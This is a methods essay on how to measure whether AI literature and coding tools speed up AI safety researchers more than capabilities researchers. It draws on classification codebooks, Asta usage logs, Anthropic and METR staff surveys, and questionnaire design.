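| Scheme | Papers covered | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research in English, 2018–2023 | about 2% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2025 | 6.4% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Two conferences, 2026 | 8.3% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, 2020 to early 2025 | 12.5% |

ETO has one of the broadest definitions of safety research but the smallest share, because it divides by all AI research, much of which never reaches a top conference. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the safety literature at about 45,000 articles for 2018–2023, and the country figures in ETO's *AI safety* imply roughly 56,000 for 2019–2024. Strauss and colleagues count only generative AI research at eleven leading institutions, and include work on reliability. The conference shares have grown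 from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 in one series, and from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 in Silva's. The conference figures exclude workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears.

Definitions matter just as much. Silva's screen also classified 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety. It put only 27% of them in safety, with 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and the rest in ethics. More than half of all the papers Silva classified as safety are about interpretability or alignment training, which includes learning from human feedback. Counting both topics as capabilities research would cut safety's share over the six years from 3.1% to 1.5%.

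### A sorting procedure

An evaluator should begin with a written codebook that defines each category and gives a ruling, with examples, on every borderline area. A good model is ETO's definition, which requires safety to be the main subject of a paper. A short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated paper does not qualify, and coders leave out papers whose relevance is unclear. Silva's codebook adds a three-point scale for whether the concern is a side note, one of two equal goals or the primary goal.

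Two people then apply the codebook to the same random sample. They should not see each other's labels or know who used the tool and how much those users gained. Otherwise, a coder who expects safety researchers to gain more could label doubtful cases to fit that expectation.

The next step is to measure how well the coders agree. The raw percentage is misleading when one category is rare. Suppose that two coders each label 2% of items as safety and that they agree on 97% of all items. This sounds excellent, but they would agree on 96.08% if they handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

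κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the items that at least one coder labelled safety, only a quarter got that label from both. Roytburg and Miller's two annotators reached 0.925, but on papers that had already passed the keyword search. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. Silva had a second language model repeat the closer reading, and the two models agreed on 85% of papers. Their kappa was only 0.46, while another statistic that is less affected by lopsided categories gave 0.79. It is best to report the raw agreement alongside kappa.

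If agreement is poor, the coders should discuss their disagreements, revise the codebook and try it on fresh items. A language model can label the remaining items, as long as people check a random sample of its labels. A second model can't replace this check, because two models can make the same mistake. Silva had a person label only the cases where the models disagreed. The main model was right in 73% of them, but we can infer little from this about its accuracy where the models agreed.

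The codebook also needs a "both" category for work with two real aims. The evaluator should report results under a narrow definition of safety, which excludes that category, and a broad one, which includes it, because the choice can reverse the result. For example, if 100 clear safety researchers have an average uplift of 1.20, 200 "both" researchers have 1.05 and 1,000 capabilities researchers have 1.12, the differential uplift is 1.08 in favour of safety when the "both" group counts as capabilities, but 0.98, in favour of capabilities, when it counts as safety.

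### What sorting errors do to the result

Even a fairly accurate classifier can hide most of a real difference between the two groups. Suppose 200 of 10,000 researchers work on safety and the rest on capabilities, and a classifier labels 90% of the safety researchers and 3% of the capabilities researchers as "safety". The "safety" group then contains 180 safety researchers and 294 capabilities researchers, so only 38% of it works on safety.

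Now suppose that the tool gives safety researchers an uplift of 1.30 and capabilities researchers 1.10, a gap of 0.20. The average in the flagged group is 1.18, because most of its members are capabilities researchers. The average among everyone else is still 1.10, since the 20 missed safety researchers disappear among 9,506 others. The gap appears as about 0.08, and the differential uplift as 1.07 instead of 1.18. In general:

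apparent gap = true gap × (safety share of the flagged group − safety share of the unflagged group)

An evaluator who knows the two shares can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by the difference between the shares, about 0.38 here. But this also magnifies the uncertainty, so a margin of error of 0.05 becomes 0.13. The correction works only if the misclassified people are typical of their own field, which is doubtful. The capabilities researchers most likely to be misclassified are those whose work resembles safety research, and the tool may help them about as much as it helps safety researchers.

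The problem arises mainly because safety work is rare. If safety made up 8.3% of the field, as it does at the 2026 conferences, 73% of the people the same classifier flagged would be safety researchers, and the measured gap would be 0.14. With safety at 2%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.2% for nine in ten flagged people to be safety researchers.

Checking the flagged group by hand is much easier because it has only 474 people. If the coders remove the 294 who don't belong, the gap is almost exactly 0.20.

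## Finding out who uses the tools and for what

After sorting researchers into safety and capabilities groups, an evaluator next needs to find out what share of each group uses the tools and for what. In an adoption survey, researchers report whether they use a tool, how often and for which tasks. A usage log is the tool's record of what people typed and clicked.

To work out an adoption rate, the evaluator also needs information about people who don't use the tool. A survey can reach them and record what kind of research they do, but its accuracy depends on people's memories and on who responds. A log contains the exact words of every query, but usually nothing about who typed it or how many similar people never signed up.

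### What the Asta logs contain

In February 2026 Ai2 released the Asta Interaction Dataset, which contains 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and other interactions from February to August 2025. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) describes the data, which come from two tools in Asta. PaperFinder returns a ranked list of papers, and ScholarQA writes a report with citations.

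The dataset covers only users who agreed to share their interactions for research. They come from "dozens of disciplines", according to Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026). Ai2 calls them researchers, but the log doesn't show whether they are. Some users asked for whole thesis chapters, and one wanted a PhD proposal that would get past plagiarism detectors. A count of queries about AI would therefore include some from students who do neither safety nor capabilities research.

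Haddad and colleagues had a language model label a random 30,000 queries by purpose and field. These were the main purposes:

| What the user wanted | ScholarQA | PaperFinder |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of a broad topic | 51.6% | 65.0% |
| Explanation of a concept | 28.2% | 23.5% |
| How one thing affects another | 19.1% | 12.0% |
| A specific fact | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| How to carry out a method | 9.1% | 8.9% |
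| A source for a claim | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| Gaps in existing research | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| Ideas or solutions | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a query can have several purposes.

The breakdown by field is less useful here because AI is not one of its 28 fields and is mixed in with the rest of computer science. Computer science queries were more likely than those in any other field to ask for ideas or solutions. If AI researchers also often ask for these, a formula based only on the time they spend on literature would miss part of what they gain from the tools.

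About half of ScholarQA's users (50.5%) and 42.1% of PaperFinder's reopened an earlier report, usually on the same day, so query counts understate how much people use the tools. Far fewer submitted nearly the same query again (18.8% and 14.8%). Among first-time users, 53% came back if their first query worked, but only 10% did if it produced an error.

It is less clear how many people use Asta regularly. Haddad and colleagues say in one place that about 40% of users made more than one query, and in another that about two-thirds did. An earlier count by Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Ai2 Scholar QA*, suggests that most people who try such a tool don't adopt it. In its first nine weeks, ScholarQA received 30,200 questions from 8,219 visitors, but only 1,075 people, about one for every eight visitors, asked questions on two different days within a 30-day period.

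### Sorting Asta's queries

Anyone can download the queries and sort them with a codebook like the one described earlier. An evaluator would pick out the computer science queries, narrow those to the ones about AI, and label each AI query as safety, capabilities, both or unclear.

Some queries are easy to classify as safety or capabilities research, but others are ambiguous. One Asta user wanted papers and ideas on quantisation, which is capabilities research because it makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. Another asked for papers on removing entire blocks from a language model. This is probably also about cost, but interpretability researchers remove parts of a model to learn what they do. A third asked whether a method of training models on checkable answers still works when some of the rewards are wrong. That user may have wanted to make training more effective,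 or may have been worried about what a model learns from faulty rewards.

The papers attached to a query can help with such cases. The dataset lists the papers each ScholarQA report cited, the papers PaperFinder displayed and the papers the user opened from either. An evaluator could run a paper classifier on these lists, though its errors would hide part of any difference between the groups. The papers a user opened are probably the best guide to what they wanted, but they are scarce. Users opened a paper from at least 15% of PaperFinder's lists and from only about 5% of ScholarQA's reports. Ai2 also publishes how often Asta's reports cite each paper, so an evaluator could quickly compare demand for the two literatures without reading any queries.

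Clicks can be a misleading measure of which group the tool serves better. Between a PaperFinder user's first and fourth queries, the rate of clicking through to papers fell by 24%, apparently because experienced users got what they needed from the list of results. A group of experienced users could therefore look less satisfied than a group of newcomers.

A bigger problem is that the public dataset has no user identifiers. Ai2 removed them to protect privacy and left only a scrambled code for each report, so nobody outside Ai2 can tell which queries came from the same person. Suppose an evaluator finds 300 safety queries and knows that the field has 1,000 researchers (both figures invented). The queries could have come from 100 researchers who made three each or from three who made 100 each, so the share of the field that has used Asta could be 10% or 0.3%.

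The missing identifiers also make the margin of error look too small. If 30 people each made ten queries about a single project, the 300 queries are closer to 30 independent observations than to 300. People's purposes also change with experience. Haddad and colleagues found that requests for a broad overview fell from 61% of users' first queries to 53% of those after their tenth. A difference in purpose between safety and capabilities queries might only mean that one group is newer to Asta, which an outsider could not check without the identifiers.

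Ai2 could solve this by publishing the number of different users behind each category of query. It wouldn't need to release the identifiers, which it kept in coded form for its own analysis. Other companies already count people in their logs. Anthropic, for example, analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, and reported that they came from about 235,000 people.

Another option is to let outside researchers study a company's private usage logs. Anthropic tried this in 2026, arguing that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use and that public datasets lean towards casual use. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the researchers' questions about each one, and the researchers receive only totals and summaries. METR, one of the three groups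 in the pilot, used this method to study about 250,000 Claude Code conversations.

A future study could use the same method to ask whether each user is doing safety research, capabilities research or neither. The question would need an "unclear" option, because Anthropic found that Claude will otherwise choose an answer even when the conversation contains little evidence. A small field might also disappear from the results, because the system protects privacy by dropping any category with too few accounts. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of accounts substantially.

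### Use by team at Anthropic

A company that studies its own staff can avoid much of this difficulty because it knows each user's team. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and ran an automated analysis of 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year (Anthropic, 2025).

Of the 132 survey respondents, 68 responded to notices in internal chat channels. The other 64 answered direct messages that Anthropic sent to 207 people on 20 teams, a response rate of 31%. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded. It warns that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part, and that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits because the survey was not anonymous.

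On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. They thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%, though such estimates can be far off. More than half used it every day for debugging, and 42% used it daily to understand code. They said they spent slightly less time on most kinds of task but got considerably more done, and that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work.

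In interviews, people said they gave Claude tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept high-level thinking and design decisions for themselves. If safety research involves more hard-to-check work than capabilities research, safety staff may delegate less of it. Some people also asked Claude questions they used to ask colleagues, and one estimated that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. For them, the counterfactual baseline is partly asking a colleague rather than using a search engine.

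The transcripts show that people were giving Claude Code longer and more varied jobs. The longest run of actions it took without human input averaged 9.8 actions in February and 21.2 in August. Work on new features rose from 14% to 37% of transcripts, and design and planning rose from 1% to 10%.

Anthropic then assigned each August transcript one main task and compared teams. Pre-training staff, who clearly work on capabilities, used Claude Code mostly to build new features (54.6%), and much of this was running extra experiments. The Alignment and Safety team was one of the two that did the most front-end work (building what people see on a screen), and it often used Claude Code to make charts of its data. But front-end work was only 7.5% of its use, compared with 7.4% for the Post-training team, which refines models after pre-training, so front-end work doesn't distinguish safety staff from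 capabilities staff.

These percentages describe the mix of tasks within each team, not how much the team used Claude Code or gained from it. A team with 100 transcripts and a team with 10,000 could have the same mix. We also can't tell from the percentages whether the extra experiments sped up pre-training research a great deal or whether most of them were barely worth running.

The study is also mainly about coding. The questionnaire behind it, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asks how often people use Claude for each of eleven tasks, from debugging to high-level planning, but none of the tasks is finding or reading papers. It does ask which team people are on and whether they do more research or engineering, so adding an item about papers would make it possible to compare how often safety and capabilities staff use AI for literature. The comparison would also need more respondents,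 since 132 people spread over at least 20 teams is fewer than seven per team on average.

### A survey of social scientists

A better model for an adoption survey comes from another field. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports on 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026. Economists, political scientists and sociologists each made up about a fifth of them, and most of the others worked in management or psychology.

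In the survey, 81% of respondents said they had used generative AI at some point to help with their research, but only 20% said they used a coding agent more than once a week. Respondents also named the agent they used, which checked that they had understood the question. The adoption rate in the earlier formulas means regular use, so a survey on literature tools should copy the question about coding agents.

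Adoption varied widely between disciplines, with 39% of the economists using coding agents regularly, compared with 25% of political scientists, 6% of public health researchers and 4% of education researchers. All were quantitative researchers who had heard about the same tools at about the same time. An adoption rate for AI researchers in general would therefore be a poor guide to the rate for safety researchers.

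Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents, more than double the rate for tenured professors. Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use them as those with typically female names, and researchers at top universities were 40% more likely to use them than those elsewhere. If safety research has a larger share of junior people than capabilities research, it might have a higher adoption rate for that reason alone. The higher rate would still be the right input for estimating differential uplift, but the survey should also compare people at the same career stage, because a gap due to age may close as older researchers adopt the tools.

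People who adopt a tool may also differ from their colleagues in ways that are harder to measure. Coding-agent users had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic points out that early adopters may have been more productive before they had the agents.

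The recruitment method is not worth copying. Anthropic emailed people an invitation to a study that offered access to Claude, which probably attracted those who were curious about it. A Columbia University page that appears to be the study's information sheet also lists a $10 gift card for the first survey. The respondents were fairly similar to an earlier group that had received a more general invitation, which is somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic still expects them to use AI more than the people who didn't respond.

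### Surveying both groups

The small 2022 questionnaire for alignment researchers had no comparison group of capabilities researchers and came before most of today's tools. A new survey would have to cover both groups in the same way, starting with the sampling frame, the list of people from which the evaluator draws the sample.

A survey sample can reasonably start with people who have recently published at the main machine-learning conferences, because they include both safety and capabilities researchers. This leaves out safety researchers who publish only on forums and company researchers who don't publish at all, so the evaluator should add Alignment Forum authors and, if possible, staff lists from companies. A tool's mailing list would be useless for drawing the sample because almost everyone on it has tried the tool.

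A simple random sample would contain too few safety researchers. If they make up about 8% of the frame, matching the share of safety papers at the 2026 conferences, 1,000 invitations would reach only about 80 of them. Sorting the frame into groups and drawing equal numbers from each works better. With 400 answers from each group, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for each adoption rate and 7 for the difference between them. With 100 from each, the margin for the difference is about 14 points, so the survey could detect only a very large gap.

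Low response rates can distort survey results more than small samples can. If users of a tool are twice as likely as non-users to answer a survey about it, a group in which 43% use the tool will appear to have 60% adoption. This bias matters most when it affects only one group. If 60% of both safety and capabilities respondents say they use the tool, but only the capabilities responses are biased in this way, the real rates are 60% for safety and 43% for capabilities, even though the survey shows no difference.

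The evaluator should report the response rate for each group separately. An invitation to a survey about "how you do research" is less likely to put off non-users than one about AI, and a gift card is a better reward than access to the tool. It also helps to follow up with a random sample of non-respondents and ask only whether they use such a tool every week. If their answers differ from the respondents', the evaluator can adjust the estimate.

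The questionnaire itself can be short. It should ask:

- how the person's working time divides between safety, capabilities and other research
- which research-synthesis tools they used in the past seven days, including the deep research modes of chatbots and any tool that only their employer's staff can use
- how often they use each one for finding papers, summarising them, checking a claim, looking for gaps and developing ideas
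- what they would have used for their latest literature task if the tool had not been available

A few trial interviews would show whether people understand the questions. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, participants completed a questionnaire about their use of AI, then thought aloud while using two literature tools, Elicit and Research Rabbit. Doing the same with a few safety and capabilities researchers could reveal, for example, that they don't think of a chatbot as a literature tool.

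The last step is to check the answers against logs. The evaluator can ask respondents to allow access to their account records or to export their own history, then compare what they said about the past week with what they did. As a hypothetical example, if logs confirm weekly use for 80% of the safety researchers who report it but only 60% of the capabilities researchers who do, the evaluator should multiply each group's reported adoption rate by its own percentage. Some people who said they didn't use a tool are also worth checking, since they may have forgotten. Anthropic's staff study found that people's reports of their coding tasks roughly matched the transcripts, but it compared overall patterns rather than individuals. Anthropic (2026) has since launched a survey of how people think AI is changing their work, and published the first results alongside usage data in its June Economic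 Index report.

### Researchers with private tools

Public logs miss researchers who use tools that only their employer provides. In a questionnaire about how staff divide their time between coding agents and conversational AI, Anthropic gives two examples of conversational AI: the public Claude website and "#ask-claude", apparently an internal chat channel. A pre-training researcher's requests for papers in that channel would not appear in the logs of Asta, Elicit or any other outside tool. Anthropic also says its engineers get early access to its newest models, so they have less reason to use anyone else's.

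A company can also run its own copy of a public tool. Singh and colleagues released ScholarQA's code so that anyone could adapt it and connect it to a different language model. Ai2 says in its *Frequently asked questions* that institutions can host Asta themselves, and that Ai2 can't see the datasets they store or process there. Researchers who use the public version may decline to share their queries if their work is confidential. Even Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers excluded customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and those who connect their own software to Claude. Most companies would presumably use Claude in one of these ways.

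Researchers without such access are probably overrepresented in Asta's logs. Asta's paper search and reports are free, whereas Singh and colleagues say many competing systems can be too expensive for widespread academic use.

Companies employ both safety and capabilities researchers, so the size of the distortion depends on what share of each group works at them. As an invented example, suppose 40% of 1,000 safety researchers and 70% of 20,000 capabilities researchers work at companies with private tools. In both groups, 60% regularly use some research-synthesis tool, but the company staff use only private ones. Public logs would then include 360 safety researchers (36% of the group) and 3,600 capabilities researchers (18%). Safety researchers would appear twice as likely to use the tools, even though the true rates are equal.

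Whether this is an error depends on the question. A funder deciding whether to support Asta can correctly count the company researchers as non-users, because they gain nothing from Asta directly. But someone studying how research-synthesis tools in general affect the balance between safety and capabilities would need to count them as users, even though they don't appear in the logs.

A survey can reach some of these people, but their employers may not let them answer. The companies could supply the missing data by publishing the share of each research team that uses AI for literature work every week. This would reveal little about the research itself. Without those figures, an evaluator can justify only a range. In the example, if nothing is known about the company staff, adoption could be from 36% to 76% for safety researchers and from 18% to 88% for capabilities researchers.

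## Asking researchers how much they gain

Once an evaluator knows who uses a research-synthesis tool, the easiest way to find out how much it helps them is to ask them. But people find it hard to judge how much they would have achieved without a tool, and if safety and capabilities researchers misjudge this by different amounts, a survey can show a difference in uplift that doesn't exist.

### METR's survey of technical workers

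METR ran one of the most detailed surveys of this kind from February to April 2026. Its 349 respondents included 87 software engineers and 48 founders and managers, as well as academics and other researchers. METR asked about gains from AI tools in general, not literature tools, and did not compare safety researchers with capabilities researchers. The survey therefore gives no estimate of differential uplift, but it shows how people answer such questions and where their answers are wrong.

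METR found most participants through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their professional contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, but a much larger share of its staff and their contacts did. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months. METR suspects that people who start and finish such a survey may have thought a lot about AI or have unusual views on using it.

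Recruiting through personal contacts could distort a comparison of safety and capabilities researchers even if everyone answered accurately. Safety researchers are probably more likely to know someone at METR, so a survey by METR might reach a wide range of them but only the most enthusiastic capabilities researchers.

METR asked respondents about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's; how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI. Value meant whatever the respondent, their team or its leadership would find valuable. The median answers to the three questions put the value of work with AI at 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI. On a separate question about speed, the median answer was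 3 times as fast.

METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure because speed includes Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI makes them quick. In its example, someone spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Their speed uplift for the whole week is 3.9 (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), even if AI did nothing for the other nine-tenths. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

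METR was also surprised that answers to the value questions differed. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month, but the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. METR expected the question about copies to produce larger numbers, because several people lose time coordinating, but it didn't clearly do so. The highest median was 43 per cent above the lowest, which may well be more than the difference between safety and capabilities researchers. If a company used one wording for its safety staff and another for its pre-training staff, it could not tell whether a difference in their answers came from uplift or from the wording.

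METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the gain that developers in an earlier METR experiment thought they were getting around then. AI had actually slowed those developers down, and they had overestimated its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average.

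To find careless answers, METR gave each response points for warning signs, such as work activities that added up to 150% of working time or more, or value and speed answers that pointed in opposite directions. It removed the 10 of the original 359 responses that had more than five points. Only about a third of responses had no warning signs. By far the most common problem was an impossible division of working time, which casts doubt on using a survey to estimate *s*, the share of time spent on literature. Most of METR's main results don't depend on how strict the filter is, although the median for speed can change.

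These checks can catch carelessness but not sincere mistakes, because someone who believes a wrong number will give consistent answers. METR therefore looked closely at the seven people who answered at least 10 times to two or more of the value questions. It was confident that the two whose work it could view publicly had overstated their gain. It was suspicious of two more because what they said AI had done for them didn't match its sense of what agents can do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. It had too little information to judge the other two. This check could only find overstatement, because it covered only the highest answers.

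METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. This is broadly consistent with a large perceived gain, but METR considers it weak evidence. A language model estimated the salaries from people's employers and locations, some people offered more than their whole salary, and most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

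### When the two groups misjudge differently

METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any subgroup it studied. METR offers four possible explanations. Its staff know about its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them, so they may have lowered their answers and made them more accurate, or they may have lowered them too far. They may do different work from the other respondents, or they may be less able to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

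If the staff do different work or can't switch tasks, AI actually helps them less. If they were correcting for METR's earlier finding, they could gain as much as everyone else but report less. The same uncertainty would affect a survey of safety and capabilities researchers. Safety researchers are probably more likely to have read METR's work, so they might report smaller gains even if the real gains were equal.

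Suppose that the true uplift is 1.3 in both groups, but that capabilities researchers overstate it by 40% and safety researchers by 10% (all invented figures). The capabilities group would report 1.82 and the safety group 1.43. The survey would then put differential uplift at 0.79, as if capabilities researchers were gaining 27 per cent more than safety researchers, when there is no difference at all. In general:

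reported differential uplift = true differential uplift × (safety researchers' overstatement factor / capabilities researchers' overstatement factor)

Here the overstatement factors are 1.1 and 1.4. If both groups overstated by 40%, both would report 1.82, and the ratio would correctly be 1. Bias therefore cancels out of the ratio only if both groups share it equally.

Even a shared bias cancels only if it multiplies the whole uplift. Suppose the true uplifts are 1.3 for safety and 1.1 for capabilities, which makes the true differential uplift 1.18. The table shows what a survey would find if both groups made the same kind of mistake:

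| Mistake made by both groups | Safety reports | Capabilities reports | Differential uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| Overstating the uplift by 40% | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.18 |
| Doubling the gain | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Adding 40 percentage points | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.13 |

We don't know which of these is closest to what people really do, so a survey can be noticeably inaccurate even if both groups are equally biased.

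This problem is especially serious for literature tools because their effects are probably small. In the earlier example, where the tool doubled the speed of literature work for both groups, the differential uplift among users was 1.09. That advantage would not show up in the survey if capabilities researchers overstated their uplift by 20% and safety researchers overstated theirs by 10%. Evaluators should therefore report how large a difference in bias would reverse the result, and whether a difference that large is plausible.

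### Polls in Anthropic's system cards

AI companies already poll their staff about these gains. Anthropic reports some of the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and risks.

For the Claude Opus 4.6 card in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. It asked whether, with better tooling, the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the five people in the last two groups had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection.

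The same people estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. In a group this small, one person can change the mean a lot. Without the 700% answer, it would have been about 115%. Medians or geometric means are safer. With geometric means, proportional errors shared by both groups also cancel exactly when one mean is divided by the other.

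Survey results also depend on who takes part. Earlier Anthropic surveys had focused on heavy users and found larger gains, so this time the company included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. But it points out that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it well. A comparison of safety and capabilities researchers should use samples with a similar mix of heavy and light users, or report results for the two kinds of user separately.

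METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that several features of this survey could have led staff to understate what the model could do. The survey opened by telling staff that their answers were a main input to deciding whether the model had reached a risk threshold. The key question was in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as anything below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it found that one of the five people had never directly answered the question.

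Any of these could also create a false difference between teams. If staff know that high answers could lead to stricter safety rules, people whose work the rules would slow down might understate their gains, and people who want the rules might overstate theirs. METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample and letting people give any percentage.

In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic reports two more surveys. In the first, one of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but this time it didn't follow up. In the second, technical staff compared their productivity with the model to their productivity without any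 AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. According to METR, this was a Slack poll of 130 people.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more detail about a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, apparently the same one. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI models, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That restriction is sensible because it excludes apps and reports that nobody would have made by hand. But output is not the same as value, and Anthropic says the true uplift was probably somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

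Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique from an AI safety nonprofit, argues that "productivity uplift" could mean at least four things: how much faster the same staff would have to work to make up for losing AI, how many more staff the company would need to do so, how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, or what fraction of the work AI does. These measures can give very different numbers for the same company. Redwood Research's low-confidence guess for the first is about 1.55 times. Kwa estimates a gain of around 2.5 times from coding agents alone, based on how much code Anthropic's staff produced a little later. Estimates for this one company range from about 1.5 to 4 times, so a 10 per cent difference between two of its teams is too small to read much into.

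Researchers can also overestimate a new tool at first. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff said that the model had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic looked into each case and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had first thought or different in kind. If one team gets a new tool a few weeks before another, this early enthusiasm could look like a difference in uplift in a survey taken during that period.

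Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives no poll figures. The company says it still collects direct estimates of productivity, but that competition makes it difficult to be fully open about them. It could publish the ratio of the gains estimated by safety staff to those estimated by capabilities staff, which would reveal less about its overall pace than the figures it released in April.

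### A questionnaire for both groups

The questionnaire for a comparison of safety and capabilities researchers can be short, and it should be, since many of METR's participants complained of survey fatigue. It should have a neutral title, such as "How researchers work", and should not mention that the aim is to compare the two fields. These are the main questions:

1. Think of the last three times you looked for, read or checked research literature. What did you want to find out, which tools did you use, and how long did it take, including any time spent checking the results?
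2. How long would each have taken with whatever you would have used if research-synthesis tools did not exist? Would you have done it at all?
3. How many hours did you work last week, and how many of them went on literature?
4. Suppose you had worked without research-synthesis tools for the past four weeks but had kept all your other tools. How many weeks would it have taken you to produce work of the same value?
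5. In those four weeks without the tools, what percentage of the value would you have produced?
6. Have you read about any studies that compare people's estimates of how much AI helps them with measurements?

Asking researchers about particular recent tasks guards against vague general impressions. The questions should cover their last three tasks, because researchers asked for "three examples" would tend to choose the ones where the tool did best. The answers also show whether safety and capabilities researchers use the tools for different kinds of work.

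Asking researchers whether they would have done a task without the tool prevents low-value extra tasks from inflating the estimated speedup. Suppose a researcher's last three tasks took one, two and one hours with the tool, and would have taken two, six and ten hours without it. The researcher did 18 hours of work in four, a speedup of 4.5. If they would never have done the ten-hour task without the tool, excluding it lowers the speedup to 2.7.

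Literature work needs its own questions because people who judge "AI" as a whole will mostly think of whatever they use it for most, which for many AI researchers is probably coding. Rethink Priorities' *Adoption and Usage of LLMs Among U.S. Tech Workers* (2025) sets a precedent by reporting weekly time savings separately for each use. Asking for weekly hours, both on literature and in total, shows how much a speedup on literature matters to the whole job. An online form can reject answers in which literature hours exceed total hours, the kind of mistake METR often found.

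The survey includes the two value questions because researchers may spend the hours they save on work that is worth little. The questions should mirror each other, so that they also show how much the wording matters. All the safety and capabilities researchers should get both questions, in random order. If safety researchers seem to gain more on one question and capabilities researchers on the other, the survey has not shown which group gains more.

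The question about earlier studies should come last so that it can't influence the other answers. It tests METR's leading explanation for its own staff's low estimates. If people who have read such studies report smaller gains, and safety researchers are more likely than capabilities researchers to have read them, the evaluator should compare the two groups separately among readers and non-readers. A more direct test is to show a random half of each group a sentence about the earlier findings before they start. The difference between the halves shows how much knowing the findings changes people's answers.

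Questions about literature alone should also need fewer respondents. For questions about AI in general, about two-thirds of answers might plausibly fall within a factor of 1.65 of the median. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error for differential uplift would then be about 15 per cent, and reducing it to 5 per cent would take about 800 in each. If answers about literature tools mostly fall within a factor of 1.2 of the median, 100 people in each group would be enough for a margin of about 5 per cent.

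Managers can act as second raters. METR recommends asking them, or a company's own productivity researchers, because their job includes judging whether AI tools are worth the money and they may be less biased than the people using them. Managers usually can't tell how long someone spent finding papers, so evaluators should ask them about the value of each person's work. Managers who oversee both safety and capabilities staff are the most useful, because if one overestimates the gains from AI by the same proportion for everyone, the error cancels when the evaluator compares the two groups.

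The evaluator should also survey the same people again, perhaps every six months. In Anthropic's Claude at Work questionnaire, staff have to recall what percentage of their work involved AI 12 months earlier and choose from bands 20 points wide. With repeated surveys, people wouldn't have to remember that far back, and asking for exact percentages would reveal changes within a band. METR hopes to survey its participants again, partly to compare their predictions with what they later report.

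Repeating the survey also removes any bias that stays constant. If the capabilities researchers who overstate by 40% see their true uplift rise from 1.3 to 1.43, they will report 1.82 and then 2.00, so the true and reported figures both rise by 10%. Comparing the surveys can show which group's uplift is growing faster, but not which group gained more to begin with, unless the first survey took place before either group had the tool. The comparison should include only people who answered both times, because those who lose interest in AI may be the first to drop out.

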